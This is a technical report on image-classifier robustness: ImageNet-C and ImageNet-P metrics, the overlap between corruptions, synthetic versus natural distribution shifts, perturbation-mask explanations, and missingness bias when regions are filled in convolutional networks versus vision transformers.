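Removing noise before classification made the overall score worse. Hosseini and colleagues had restored most of Cloud Vision's original labels by filtering pictures known to contain impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a different filter, which estimates how much noise each picture contains, and ResNet-50's mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suggest that the filter also slightly blurred noise-free pictures by removing fine detail. Filtering can therefore increase errors when the type of damage is unknown.

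### Counting flips in ImageNet-P

ImageNet-P tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same when a picture barely changes. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames made from each validation photograph, using ten types of change: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, and small shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale.

In most sequences, each frame is a slightly altered version of the one before. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the answer changes:

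FP = number of steps with f(frame j) ≠ f(frame j − 1) / total number of steps

If a sequence has 31 frames and the answer changes three times, the flip probability is 3 / 30, or 10 per cent.

Noise sequences are scored differently because their frames have no natural order. Every frame after the first is the clean photograph with a fresh sample of noise, so neighbouring frames have unrelated noise patterns. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore compare each noisy frame with the clean one. Suppose noise changes the answer from "cat" to "fox" in a random 20 per cent of frames. Comparing each frame with the clean one gives a flip probability of 20 per cent, whereas comparing neighbours would give 32 per cent (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), because the answer would change both when "fox" appears and when it disappears.

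The flip rate is a network's flip probability divided by AlexNet's, again usually multiplied by 100. The mean flip rate, or mFR, is the average flip rate over the ten types of change.

| Change | AlexNet, flip probability (%) | ResNet-50, flip probability (%) | ResNet-50, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.65 | 14.0 | 59 |
| Shot noise | 30.06 | 17.4 | 58 |
| Motion blur | 9.30 | 6.0 | 64 |
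| Zoom blur | 5.94 | 4.3 | 72 |

ResNet-50's flip probabilities are again calculated from the other two columns. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the noise as minute, but it changes about one in seven of ResNet-50's answers. For motion blur, a flip probability of 6 per cent per step means nearly two changes of answer over 30 steps.

The noise and blur rows do not show that noise is more harmful, because flips are counted differently in the two kinds of sequence and the strengths of the changes also differ. If a classifier changes its answer at the tenth frame of a blur sequence and keeps the new answer to the end, that counts as one flip. In a noise sequence, the same answers would count as a flip for every frame from the tenth onwards.

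Stability and accuracy are separate properties. The very small SqueezeNet has a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet, but its predictions flip about 35 per cent of the time under Gaussian noise. VGG-19 has a worse mCE than ResNet-18 (88.9 against 84.7) but a better mean flip rate (66.9 against 72.8). VGG-19's advantage in stability comes mainly from shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. The two networks are almost equally stable under noise, and ResNet-18 is more stable under motion blur. Flip probability does not measure whether an answer is correct, so a network can score well by repeating the same mistake.

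Hendrycks and Dietterich left out confidences because of calibration, so a fall in confidence from 0.9 to 0.5 doesn't count unless the top class changes. Another measure partly fills this gap by tracking changes in the order of the five highest-scoring classes. ResNet-50 scores 78.3 on this measure against AlexNet's 100, a smaller improvement than in mean flip rate, where it scores 58.0. Much of the reordering therefore happens below first place, which the flip rate doesn't measure.

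### How the scoring affects the ranking

ResNet-50 misclassifies about 61 per cent of the pictures on average over all 75 distortions, against about 79 per cent for AlexNet. Its mCE of 76.7 is higher than its error rate because mCE divides its errors by AlexNet's. Orhan and Lake explain that this division gives the corruptions roughly similar weight in the final score.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate gives more credit for each picture corrected on the corruptions that AlexNet handled best. Suppose one change to a network cuts its brightness error by 10 percentage points and another cuts its impulse noise error by 15. The first improves the Corruption Error for brightness by 10 / 56.5, or 17.7 points, while the second improves the Corruption Error for impulse noise by 15 / 92.3, or 16.3 points. The first change gets the better mCE although the second corrects more pictures. Hendrycks and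 Dietterich note that any baseline would work, even one with 100 per cent error, which would turn the mCE into a plain average of error rates. The choice of baseline can affect close rankings, but it can't explain a gap as large as the one between AlexNet and ResNet-50.

*SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image representations, leaves out severity 5, the strongest, because the distortion often hides the object. If the object isn't visible, a wrong answer is no evidence of which features the network uses. Hendrycks and Dietterich call the classifiers "decidedly subhuman", but they did not test people on ImageNet-C. Testing people at each severity would show how much of the error is avoidable.

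The file format also affects the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved every corrupted picture as a lightly compressed JPEG, so the Gaussian noise test is a test of noise followed by compression, which may remove some of the noise. The effect is probably small for most networks, but some are unusually sensitive to compression. SqueezeNet, for example, has a Corruption Error of 134 on the much stronger JPEG corruption. The benchmark's instructions, which Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness (ICLR 2019)* reproduces, still recommend the saved files over newly generated ones. Using the saved files means that everyone tests on identical pictures, with the same random noise.

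### Overlapping corruptions and the missing fill

Fifteen corruptions are not necessarily fifteen independent tests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, measured how far they overlap by training networks on one corruption and testing them on another. Their measure of robustness, R, is accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. They calculate how much R rises compared with a network trained only on clean pictures. For two corruptions, c1 and c2, the overlapping score is

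O = ½ × [(rise on c2 after training on c1) / (rise on c2 after training on c2) + (rise on c1 after training on c2) / (rise on c1 after training on c1)]

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose training on blur raises R by 0.4 on blur and 0.1 on noise, while training on noise raises R by 0.5 on noise and 0.2 on blur. The score is then ½ × (0.1 / 0.5 + 0.2 / 0.4) = 0.35. A score of 1 would mean that training on either corruption works as well as training on the other.

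Laugros and colleagues calculated the scores for every pair of ImageNet-C corruptions, using 100 ImageNet classes and two network designs. The three kinds of noise overlapped strongly. The corruptions that damage texture (blur, noise, pixelation and JPEG compression) also overlapped significantly. They make up nine of the 15 corruptions, so a method that helps with fine detail can improve the mCE by reducing errors on many of them at once.

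They then tested four ResNet-50 networks whose training methods had lowered their mCE. The average Corruption Error fell by 10 to 22 points on the noises, blurs and pixelation, but by only 5 to 10 on the other seven corruptions. Laugros and colleagues attribute the difference to the imbalance in ImageNet-C, since three of the four methods had used the benchmark as their reference. Damage to fine detail may instead be easier to train against. Either way, a lower mCE is stronger evidence of resistance to noise and blur than of resistance to fog or changes in brightness.

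The imbalance would matter less if noise and blur were also the most common problems in practice, but the mCE weights all 15 corruptions equally rather than by frequency.

None of the 15 corruptions fills a region with one colour. The contrast corruption comes closest, because it blends the whole picture with its average colour. Spatter, one of the reserve corruptions, paints brown blobs of mud at severities 4 and 5. Laugros and colleagues found that a one-colour border and a one-colour square had no overlap with any of the 15. Three of the four improved networks did worse than the standard ResNet-50 on both fills. On the square, their Corruption Errors were 69 to 72, compared with 63 for the standard network. A low mCE therefore doesn't show that a network handles constant fill well.

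### Artificial damage and real photographs

A network that handles these computer-made corruptions well may still fail on unfamiliar photographs. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They call a change synthetic if it was made by modifying existing images, and natural if the images are unmodified. Their synthetic tests included all the ImageNet-C corruptions. Their natural tests included ImageNetV2, a new collection made to reproduce the original test set, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.

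Like Hendrycks and Dietterich, they wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy. Instead of subtracting the clean error, they plotted 78 ordinary models and fitted a curve, β, that predicts a model's accuracy on the new pictures from its accuracy on the standard ones. Effective robustness is the distance above the curve:

effective robustness = accuracy on new pictures − β(accuracy on standard pictures)

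If the curve predicts 70 per cent for a model that achieves 72 per cent, its effective robustness is 2 percentage points. This measure avoids the main weakness of Relative mCE because it compares each model with what is normal for models of similar accuracy.

On the natural tests, standard accuracy explained almost all the variation between ordinary models, with an r² of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet. Most models with special training for robustness did no better than their standard accuracy predicted. The main exceptions had trained on far more data, but their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. Several models trained on a billion Instagram images, for example, scored 1.5 points above the prediction, while one trained on 300 million images scored 0.23 points below it. Taori and colleagues conclude that robustness to synthetic changes is at most a weak predictor of robustness to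 the natural ones they tested.

Part of the problem may be the choice of corruptions. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) assembled other sets of artificial corruptions and found that they predicted results on three collections of unusual images better than ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P did. But the researchers had tuned their selection method to produce high correlations with natural changes, so some advantage was to be expected.

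Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, replied with a more direct comparison. They collected 1,000 real blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes and asked whether methods that reduce errors on artificial blur also reduce them on real blur. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), which reports the same experiment, explains that they found the photographs on Flickr by searching for a class name together with the word "blurry". The supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* gives the error rates for ResNet-50 and several variants, including these:

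| Network | Average error on ImageNet-C's four blurs (%) | Error on real blurry photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| With pretraining on a larger ImageNet collection | 59 | 54.8 |
| With added self-attention | 62 | 56.5 |
| With training on adversarial perturbations | 74 | 71.6 |

The four networks rank in the same order in both columns. This is good evidence that artificial blur is a useful stand-in for real blur, although the comparison does not test noise. With only 1,000 photographs, an error rate near 58 per cent has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 2.2-point gain from self-attention is uncertain on its own. The figures are also not adjusted for clean accuracy, so a method that produces a better classifier overall could lower the error rates in both columns.

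The two findings are compatible because real blur damages a photograph much as artificial blur does, while ObjectNet changes the scene and leaves the picture sharp. In other tests by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, robustness to one change also did not always carry over to another. Self-attention and pretraining helped on ImageNet-C and on the real blurry photographs, but not on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sketches, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes. Training on more varied distortions helped on all three, but did not help much on clothing photographs that varied in size, angle and how much of the item was hidden.

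## Deletion masks that edit only part of a picture

Blur or noise across a whole photograph damages both the object and its surroundings, so a wrong answer does not show which part the classifier needed. Editing one region at a time can show this. The simplest method moves a grey square around the picture. A later method searches for the region whose removal most disrupts the classification.

### The sliding grey square

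A classifier could label ships correctly by responding to the water around them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether their network, a modified AlexNet, depended on the object or on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across a picture and recorded the network's confidence in the correct class at each position. Plotting these values gives a map, with the lowest values where the square covers the parts the network depended on most.

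One example shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face with a grey square sharply lowered the confidence in "Pomeranian", and the answer changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. With the square in most other positions, the answer stayed "Pomeranian". Removing evidence for the dog can be enough to make "tennis ball" the top answer, even though the square added nothing that looked like a ball.

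Zeiler and Fergus mapped how covering each part of a picture changed the classifier's confidence, and compared these maps with the responses of the most strongly activated filter in the last convolutional layer. In a photograph of a car, that filter responded to lettering on the car, but covering a wheel lowered the confidence most. In a picture with several objects, the filter responded to faces, but the confidence depended on a dog. The network's answer combines many filters, so the strongest response does not always show what the answer depends on.

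In a separate test, the researchers covered the same part of the face in photographs of five dogs and recorded which internal responses rose and which fell. They then measured how often the direction of change differed between dogs. In the last convolutional layer, this disagreement was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. Hiding an eye or the nose therefore had a more consistent effect across dogs than hiding a random part. Two layers later, the difference between facial features and random parts had almost disappeared.

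These demonstrations are small, and the square has a fixed size and covers only one place at a time. If a dog's face and body are each enough for the classifier to answer correctly, covering either one changes little, and the map shows no important region. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) adds that grey patches produce unrealistic pictures and coarse maps.

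### One mask for three edits

Fong and Vedaldi replaced the square with a mask that can take many shapes and cover several places at once. The mask gives each pixel u a number m(u) between 0 and 1. In the convention used here, 1 keeps the pixel and 0 applies the full edit:

constant fill: new(u) = m(u) × old(u) + [1 − m(u)] × average colour

noise: new(u) = m(u) × old(u) + [1 − m(u)] × random colour

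blur: new(u) = Gaussian average of the old pixels around u, with σ = 10 × [1 − m(u)]

The blur formula printed in the 2017 paper has σ = 10 × m(u), which would blur exactly the pixels the other two formulas keep. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) uses 1 − m(u), as this report does.

Where m(u) is 0.5, constant fill moves the pixel halfway to the fill colour, and blur uses a σ of 5. Full-strength noise replaces the pixel completely here, whereas the whole-image experiments added noise to the original pixel values.

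Full-strength blur keeps some of the picture. At σ = 10, smooth stripes that repeat every 40 pixels retain about 29 per cent of their contrast, while those that repeat every 8 pixels vanish. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a trade-off in choosing σ. Slight blur adds almost no artefacts but removes hardly any information, and very strong blur turns the picture into something close to a constant colour.

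### Searching for the smallest harmful edit

Fong and Vedaldi call their search a "deletion game". Its aim is to find the smallest edit that makes the confidence in a chosen class collapse. In its simplest form, the computer looks for the mask with the lowest cost:

cost = λ₁ × [sum of (1 − m) over the mask] + confidence in the class after the edit

The sum measures how much of the picture the mask edits, and λ₁ sets the penalty for editing it. Suppose the penalty for editing the whole picture is 0.5. Three possible masks, with invented confidences, compare as follows.

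| Share of picture edited | Price of the edit | Confidence after it | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The 10 per cent mask wins. The larger mask suppresses the class slightly more, but not by enough to justify the extra area.

The computer can't try every mask, so it starts with a circle in the centre of the picture, just large enough to remove nearly all the classifier's confidence. At each of 300 steps, it uses the classifier's gradients to calculate how a small change to each mask value would alter the loss, then adjusts all the values in the direction that lowers it. The chosen region therefore depends on the classifier, even though the edit inside it is ordinary blur, noise or fill.

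The search can also run in reverse, as a "preservation game" that looks for the smallest region that keeps the confidence high. The two games can select different regions when a picture contains more evidence than the classifier needs. If a dog's face and body are each sufficient, the deletion game has to remove both, while the preservation game needs to keep only one. Fong and Vedaldi got better maps from deletion. They explain that there is always some evidence to remove, whereas raising a low confidence may be hard without creating artefacts.

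### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

An unrestricted search for a mask can lower a classifier's confidence without deleting the object. Fong and Vedaldi give two examples with GoogLeNet. In one, confidence in "espresso" fell from 0.9964 to 0.0000 after a mask added intricate swirls along the rim of the cup. In the other, confidence in "maypole" fell from 0.9568 to 0.0000 after a mask added sharp marks to the sky without deleting the pole.

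The maypole mask used constant fill. Because the search controls where the fill begins and ends, it can add new patterns to the image. An average-coloured patch against a blue sky creates an edge that was not in the photograph, and noise creates sharp colour contrasts between neighbouring pixels. A network may respond to these patterns much as it does to an adversarial perturbation. Blur leaves less room for new patterns because it only mixes the colours of nearby pixels. It barely changes a clear sky, where those colours are already similar.

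The two pictures illustrate the problem but do not measure how much safer blur is. The espresso search applied all three edits together, so blur may have contributed to the swirls. The searches also used different settings.

Fong and Vedaldi reduced the artefacts by restricting the mask. They used a grid of only 28 × 28 values, enlarged it to the size of the picture and softened it, so that it could not trace fine patterns. They also changed the cost:

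cost = λ₁ × [sum of (1 − m)] + λ₂ × [sum of |difference between neighbouring mask values|³] + average confidence over small random shifts of the picture

The λ₂ term is the smoothness penalty. If the mask drops from 1 to 0 in a single step, the cubed difference is 1, but if it drops in ten steps of 0.1, the cubed differences add up to only 0.01. The term therefore penalizes hard edges and isolated specks much more than one broad, soft-edged region.

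The random shifts, or jitter, move the picture by a few pixels relative to the mask. A mask that works only when its edges line up with particular pixels will fail on many of the shifted pictures, so the classifier's average confidence stays high and the search rejects the mask. A mask that covers all of an important region still works after a small shift.

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which compares many explanation methods, describes these measures as key to producing visually convincing masks. This also calls for caution, since a smooth, connected mask looks sensible partly because the measures exclude anything else, including patterns the network really is sensitive to.

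Fong and colleagues later criticised this objective function because it adds confidence, area and smoothness, which have no common unit. Different values of λ₁ and λ₂ give different masks, with no clear way to choose between them. Their 2019 method fixes the area instead. It finds the best smooth mask that keeps, for example, 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the picture, then selects the smallest area that reaches a required score. For one photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15 per cent of the picture and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the unblurred picture. Blurring only the most important 20 per cent or so lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

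### The flute, the spoon and the bumper

Fong and Vedaldi used blur with the restricted mask for most of their 2017 results. To check a mask's result, they also edited simple boxes within pictures, some based on the mask and others chosen for comparison.

| Class | Region edited | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flute | Learned mask | 0.9973 | 0.0007 |
| Chocolate sauce | Box around the jar of sauce | 0.610 | 0.351 |
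| Chocolate sauce | Box based on the mask, which marked the spoon | 0.610 | 0.015 |
| Pickup truck | Box around the rear bumper | 0.717 | 0.850 |
| Pickup truck | Box based on the mask, which marked the upper half | 0.717 | 0.018 |

The flute result shows that blurring the masked region lowered GoogLeNet's confidence in "flute", but it does not show which property of the region mattered. Strong blur removes surface detail and sharp outlines, and it mixes the colours of a thin object with those around it. Any of these changes could explain the drop, and so could the unfamiliar look of a blurred patch in a sharp photograph.

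The important region can be something other than the object in the label. Most of the confidence in "chocolate sauce" depended on the spoon, not on the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that spoons are more common than jars in the training photographs of this class, which appeared to be true of the ones they examined. A full count would test this explanation. Editing the jar still removed more than 0.25 of the confidence, so the classifier also used the jar.

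The researchers blurred the truck's bumper because another method of finding important regions had highlighted it. Confidence in "pickup" rose, which contradicts the idea that the bumper was strong evidence for that class. The odds of "pickup" against all other classes combined went from about 2.5:1 to about 5.7:1. This could happen without the blurred bumper looking more like a pickup's. If the bumper had mainly supported another kind of vehicle, losing it would raise the odds even if the score for "pickup" had not changed.

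The masks can also show what a classifier responds to when it misclassifies a picture. GoogLeNet correctly classified only four of the 50 validation photographs of sunglasses, yet the masks for "sunglasses" marked the glasses in most of them. A failure to respond to the glasses therefore doesn't fully explain the low accuracy.

### Tests on thousands of pictures

Single photographs can't show whether the method works in general. For larger tests, Fong and Vedaldi needed a measure that allows for differences in starting confidence. Let p₀ be the confidence on the original picture, p_b the confidence when the whole picture is blurred, and p the confidence after the local edit. The normalised score is

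p′ = (p − p_b) / (p₀ − p_b)

The score p′ is 1 for the original picture and 0 for the fully blurred one. If p₀ = 0.90, p_b = 0.10 and p = 0.30, then p′ = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25, so the local edit lowers p by 75 per cent as much as blurring the whole picture does. The score can exceed 1, as it would for the truck with the edited bumper. The paper's footnote gives the numerator as p − p₀, which doesn't match the paper's own graph because it would make the score 0 for the original picture and −1 for the fully blurred one.

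The researchers then tested whether the masks depended on hidden artefacts. They removed any subtle structure by smoothing each mask further and converting it into a plain region, with every pixel either kept or edited. They applied these simplified masks to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with constant fill, noise and blur. The normalised score dropped quickly as the region grew for all three edits, even though the search for masks had used only blur.

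The agreement makes it unlikely that the masks worked only because of something specific to blur. It is weaker evidence of which features the regions contained. Blur keeps broad colours and shading that full-strength noise and constant fill remove, so the drop under blur suggests that this coarse information was often not enough.

Blurring a larger region tends to lower the score more, wherever the region is, so the researchers also compared the learned masks with other methods. For each method, they looked for the smallest box that removed 80, 90, 95 or 99 per cent of the normalised score when blurred. On average, boxes based on the learned masks were smaller than those from six other methods, including the sliding square. However, the learned masks had an advantage because the search had already optimised them for blur on the same network.

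The learned masks did worse than the sliding square in a "pointing game", which counts how often the most important point on a map lies on the object. On about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the learned masks succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, the sliding square 44.5 per cent, and always pointing at the centre 27.9 per cent. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their method often failed on very small objects, which they attribute to the penalties on area and roughness. The test also counts a correctly identified spoon as a mistake if the labelled object is something else.

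The same test also allows a comparison of fill and blur using fixed shapes instead of a free search. Squares of average colour, 35 pixels wide, scored 44.5 per cent, and soft-edged blurred discs of the same width scored 45.4 per cent. Blur's advantage was small, and the soft edges may account for some of it. This suggests that the striking artefacts came largely from searching freely for a mask shape.

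### Eyes and feet in 76 animal classes

The masks for animals seemed to delete faces more than feet. To test this, Fong and Vedaldi used 3,558 photographs from 76 classes in which people had marked the positions of visible eyes and feet. They averaged the mask in a 5 × 5-pixel window around each marked point. A lower average means the search deleted more of that area to suppress the class.

The average mask value was lower for eyes than for feet in all 76 classes. Tigers' feet had 3.82 times the mask value of their eyes, while the ratio for bison was only 1.07. *Supplementary Materials for "Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation"* also gives average ratios for groups of animals.

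| Group | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 |

The consistency across classes is good evidence that the area around the eyes mattered more than the area around the feet. However, each value in the 28 × 28 grid covers 8 × 8 pixels before softening, so in many photographs the measurement includes much of the face, not only the eyes. The search also starts from a circle in the centre, which could favour faces if feet are usually nearer the edge of the picture.

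### Noise on the object or on the background

A learned mask depends on how well the search worked and on the penalties. Masks can instead follow outlines that people drew without reference to the classifier. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) uses such outlines from RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 ImageNet photographs. RIVAL10 combines 20 ImageNet classes into ten broader ones, such as "ship" and "bird", and paid workers outlined the object in every picture.

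The researchers added Gaussian noise to either the object or the background. They used seven noise strengths, with standard deviations from 30 to 210 grey levels, and repeated each test ten times on about 5,000 test pictures. They kept the weights of each pretrained network fixed and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every model then exceeded 90 per cent accuracy on clean pictures.

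Let a(object) be the accuracy with noise on the object, a the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the average of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS, is

RFS = [a − a(object)] / [2 × min(ā, 1 − ā)]

A positive value means noise on the object does more harm. The denominator is the largest gap possible for a model with that average accuracy. If the two accuracies are 0.80 and 0.60, the average is 0.70 and the RFS is 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33. If they are 0.95 and 0.85, the average is 0.90 and the RFS is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.50. The more accurate model has the higher RFS despite its smaller gap, so a ranking by RFS can differ from a ranking by percentage points lost.

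On average, noise on the object did more harm, but the balance varied with training and architecture:

- ResNets trained on adversarial perturbations had the lowest RFS, well below that of ordinary ResNets. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues, because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to attack.
- SimCLR, a ResNet that learns by matching altered views of the same picture without using labels, had the next lowest. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures to captions, also had a lower RFS than ordinary training gave, both with ResNets and with transformers.
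- In vision transformers, RFS rose with the noise level, while in ResNets it stayed about the same. At low noise levels, some transformers had a lower RFS than ResNets.
- DeiT, a transformer trained only on the standard ImageNet classes with heavily altered pictures, had a much lower RFS than the standard vision transformer. The researchers suggest that the alterations made it more sensitive to backgrounds, but the standard version had also trained on a larger set of ImageNet photographs.

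Background and object usually differ in size, so equal noise per pixel puts more total noise on the larger region. The researchers repeated the test with the same total amount of noise in each region and found nearly identical trends. Region size is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between models.

The class also mattered. For ships, noise on the background often harmed classification more than noise on the ship. Maps of the networks' important regions highlighted water for ships, and branches and feeders for birds. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) call such cues spurious, meaning that they occur with the label in the data but do not make it correct. A highway behind a car is another example. These cues may be more useful when there are only ten classes. Water helps distinguish a ship from a truck, but it does little to distinguish an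 ocean liner from a container ship, which are separate classes in ImageNet.

As with the blurred flute, the drop shows that the model's answer depends on a region under a particular edit. Noise on the background may hide water that helps the model, but it also adds grain that can affect the answer even when the background held no evidence. A low RFS can therefore mean that a model uses the background more, as Moayeri and colleagues conclude, or that noise beside an object disrupts the model's predictions more.

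A second edit, which replaced backgrounds with grey, gives some support to the researchers' conclusion. The adversarially trained ResNets and SimCLR again lost the most accuracy, while transformers did well. When the researchers trained new final layers on the grey-background pictures, only the transformers' features allowed high accuracy. However, the grey fill may also have influenced the models' answers.

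## Filling a region with one colour, and how the fill becomes evidence

When a grey or black patch changes a classifier's answer, the cause may be the patch itself rather than the loss of what it covers. Jain and colleagues call such errors missingness bias. They measured it by covering ImageNet photographs square by square. A convolutional network needed some colour in place of each square, while a vision transformer could run with the square left out.

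### Why a convolutional network can't take a hole

A convolutional unit's input has no separate code for "absent", and a missing number would leave its weighted sum undefined, so a removed pixel must be given some value. Zero seems a natural choice because zero times any weight is zero, which drops the pixel from the sum. The unit still gives the same output as it would if the photograph really contained a pixel of that value.

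Zero also stands for different colours in different systems. It is black in raw pixel values, but many systems first subtract the average colour of the training photographs, which makes zero a mid-grey.

The border of the fill can also look like a real outline to a classifier. A filter that subtracts the pixel on its left from the pixel on its right gives 0 on a plain wall of brightness 120. At the side of a black square on that wall, it gives 120 or −120, as strong a response as a real outline would produce. Jain and colleagues divided each 224-pixel picture into a 14 × 14 grid of squares, each 16 pixels wide. If half of the 196 squares turn black at random, about half of the 364 borders between neighbouring squares have black on only one side. That adds roughly 2,900 pixels of straight edge along a regular grid.

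### Mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons

The main test compared ResNet-50, with 26 million weights, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer with 22 million. Jain and colleagues trained both on ImageNet, altering the images only with random crops and mirroring. They then removed squares one after another from 10,000 validation photographs, painting the squares black for ResNet-50 and deleting the matching tokens for ViT-S.

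They removed the squares in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. Saliency came from a map of which parts of the picture mattered most to an ordinary ResNet-50. They removed the same squares in the same order for both networks.

When different sets of squares in a photograph of a flatworm were blacked out, ResNet-50 classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" and "cliff dwelling". ViT-S's label either stayed "flatworm" or changed to "sea slug".

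To see whether this was typical, the researchers counted how often each network gave each answer. The validation set has the same number of photographs in every class, so a good classifier spreads its answers almost evenly. With half of each picture black, many of ResNet-50's answers fell into a few classes that had nothing to do with the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Entropy measures how evenly the answers spread:

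H = −[q(1) × log₂ q(1) + … + q(1000) × log₂ q(1000)]

Here q(k) is the share of answers that go to class k. An even spread over 1,000 classes gives an entropy of 9.97 bits. If half the answers were split equally among three classes and the rest equally among the other 997, the entropy would be about 6.8 bits. ResNet-50's entropy fell sharply as squares turned black, in all three orders, while ViT-S's stayed high.

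This drift is the strongest evidence that the fill itself affects the answer. Losing information should make a network less accurate, but it doesn't explain why so many wrong answers are objects that look like a grid of dark squares. Sun and Lampert saw a similar effect when NASNetAlarge labelled pure black-and-white noise "window screen".

ResNet-50 also changed its answers quickly when the least salient squares were removed first. If only the loss of evidence mattered, removing those squares should have made little difference at the start. But saliency only roughly indicates importance, and backgrounds sometimes contain real evidence, such as the water around ships.

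When the fill changed a model's answer to a photograph, the researchers used WordNet to measure how closely the new answer was related to the old one. WordNet is a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy, with two breeds of dog close together and a dog far from a carton. Once 25 per cent of the picture was black, ResNet-50's new answers were largely unrelated to its original ones, while ViT-S's were still related. These results are averages over only the photographs whose answer changed, so they don't mean that covering a quarter of a picture makes most answers nonsense.

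The researchers got very similar results when they used the average colour, one random colour per picture or a random colour for every pixel instead of black. Other convolutional networks, including VGG-16 and a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial perturbations, had the same bias. ResNet-50 also had it when the covered regions followed contours in the photograph.

The bias was weaker for very large squares. This fits the idea that edges cause the bias, since blacking out half of a grid of 56-pixel squares adds only about 700 pixels of edge. But large squares also leave larger visible pieces, which could help the network regardless of the edges.

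Another experiment shows how the bias can mislead someone testing a model. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S to list all the objects in a picture, then removed the people from 21,634 COCO photographs. They blacked out the people for ResNet-50 and dropped the tokens covering them for ViT-S. ResNet-50's list of other objects changed more. Some change is reasonable, because a person can be a clue to a nearby bicycle. But the same people were missing for both networks, so the larger change in ResNet-50 may come partly from the black boxes.

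### Black squares and dropped tokens in transformers

The main comparison changes both the network and the edit, so Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S on pictures with black squares. It was much less affected than ResNet-50 on all three measures, and dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further. A large part of the advantage therefore comes from the transformer or its training, and only the rest from dropping tokens.

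The researchers deleted the unwanted patches' tokens after the network had added the position codes and before the first self-attention layer. Self-attention still works with 100 tokens instead of 196, and the remaining tokens keep their original positions. A black patch, by contrast, still becomes a token, and self-attention can mix its information into the other tokens.

The 16-pixel squares also match the transformer's patches exactly, so each patch is either fully visible or fully black, and no token contains a black edge. Black shapes that cut across patches would be a harder test for ViT-S.

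Other evidence suggests that transformers cope better with covered pictures. Jain and colleagues cite *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), in which Naseer and colleagues found that masking large regions reduced accuracy faster in convolutional networks than in transformers. Measuring accuracy complements counting changed answers, because a network can keep an answer that was wrong from the start. ResNet-50 and ViT-S are similar in size and learned from the same photographs, although their training schedules differed, so the usual objection that such comparisons pit large transformers against small convolutional networks has little force for this pair.

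The advantage can almost disappear when the fill replaces the whole background. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a larger transformer, on ImageNet-9, which sorts ImageNet objects into nine broad groups.

| Background | ResNet-50, accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.2 | 79.4 |
| From another picture in the same group | 72.8 | 75.6 |
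| From a randomly chosen picture | 58.7 | 62.5 |
| Neutral fill | 60.1 | 64.0 |

The neutral fill lowered accuracy by 16.1 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 15.4 for ViT-B/16. One connected fill creates a single border around the object instead of a grid, which may explain why ResNet-50, the convolutional network, did not lose much more than ViT-B/16. Real backgrounds from random pictures lowered accuracy slightly more than the fill did, so most of the loss probably comes from missing or misleading context. The fill may still have contributed, because replacing a misleading background with it recovered only 1.4 or 1.5 points, and a harmless replacement might have recovered more.

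### Removing a region halfway through the network

The effect of dropping tokens depends on when they are dropped. In their main experiment, Wang and Lu removed cues from a network's internal responses after several layers had processed them. They avoided black fill and blur because these would create pictures unlike the training photographs. Instead, they paired each picture with a version in which only the cue differed, such as the same bird on land instead of water.

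They ran the classifier on both versions. At one layer, they took the responses at the cue's location from the second run and copied them into the first, then let the first run continue. If z is the score of the class that the network originally chose, the share of the cue's effect that the swap removes is

W = [z(original) − z(after the swap)] / [z(original) − z(cue-free picture)]

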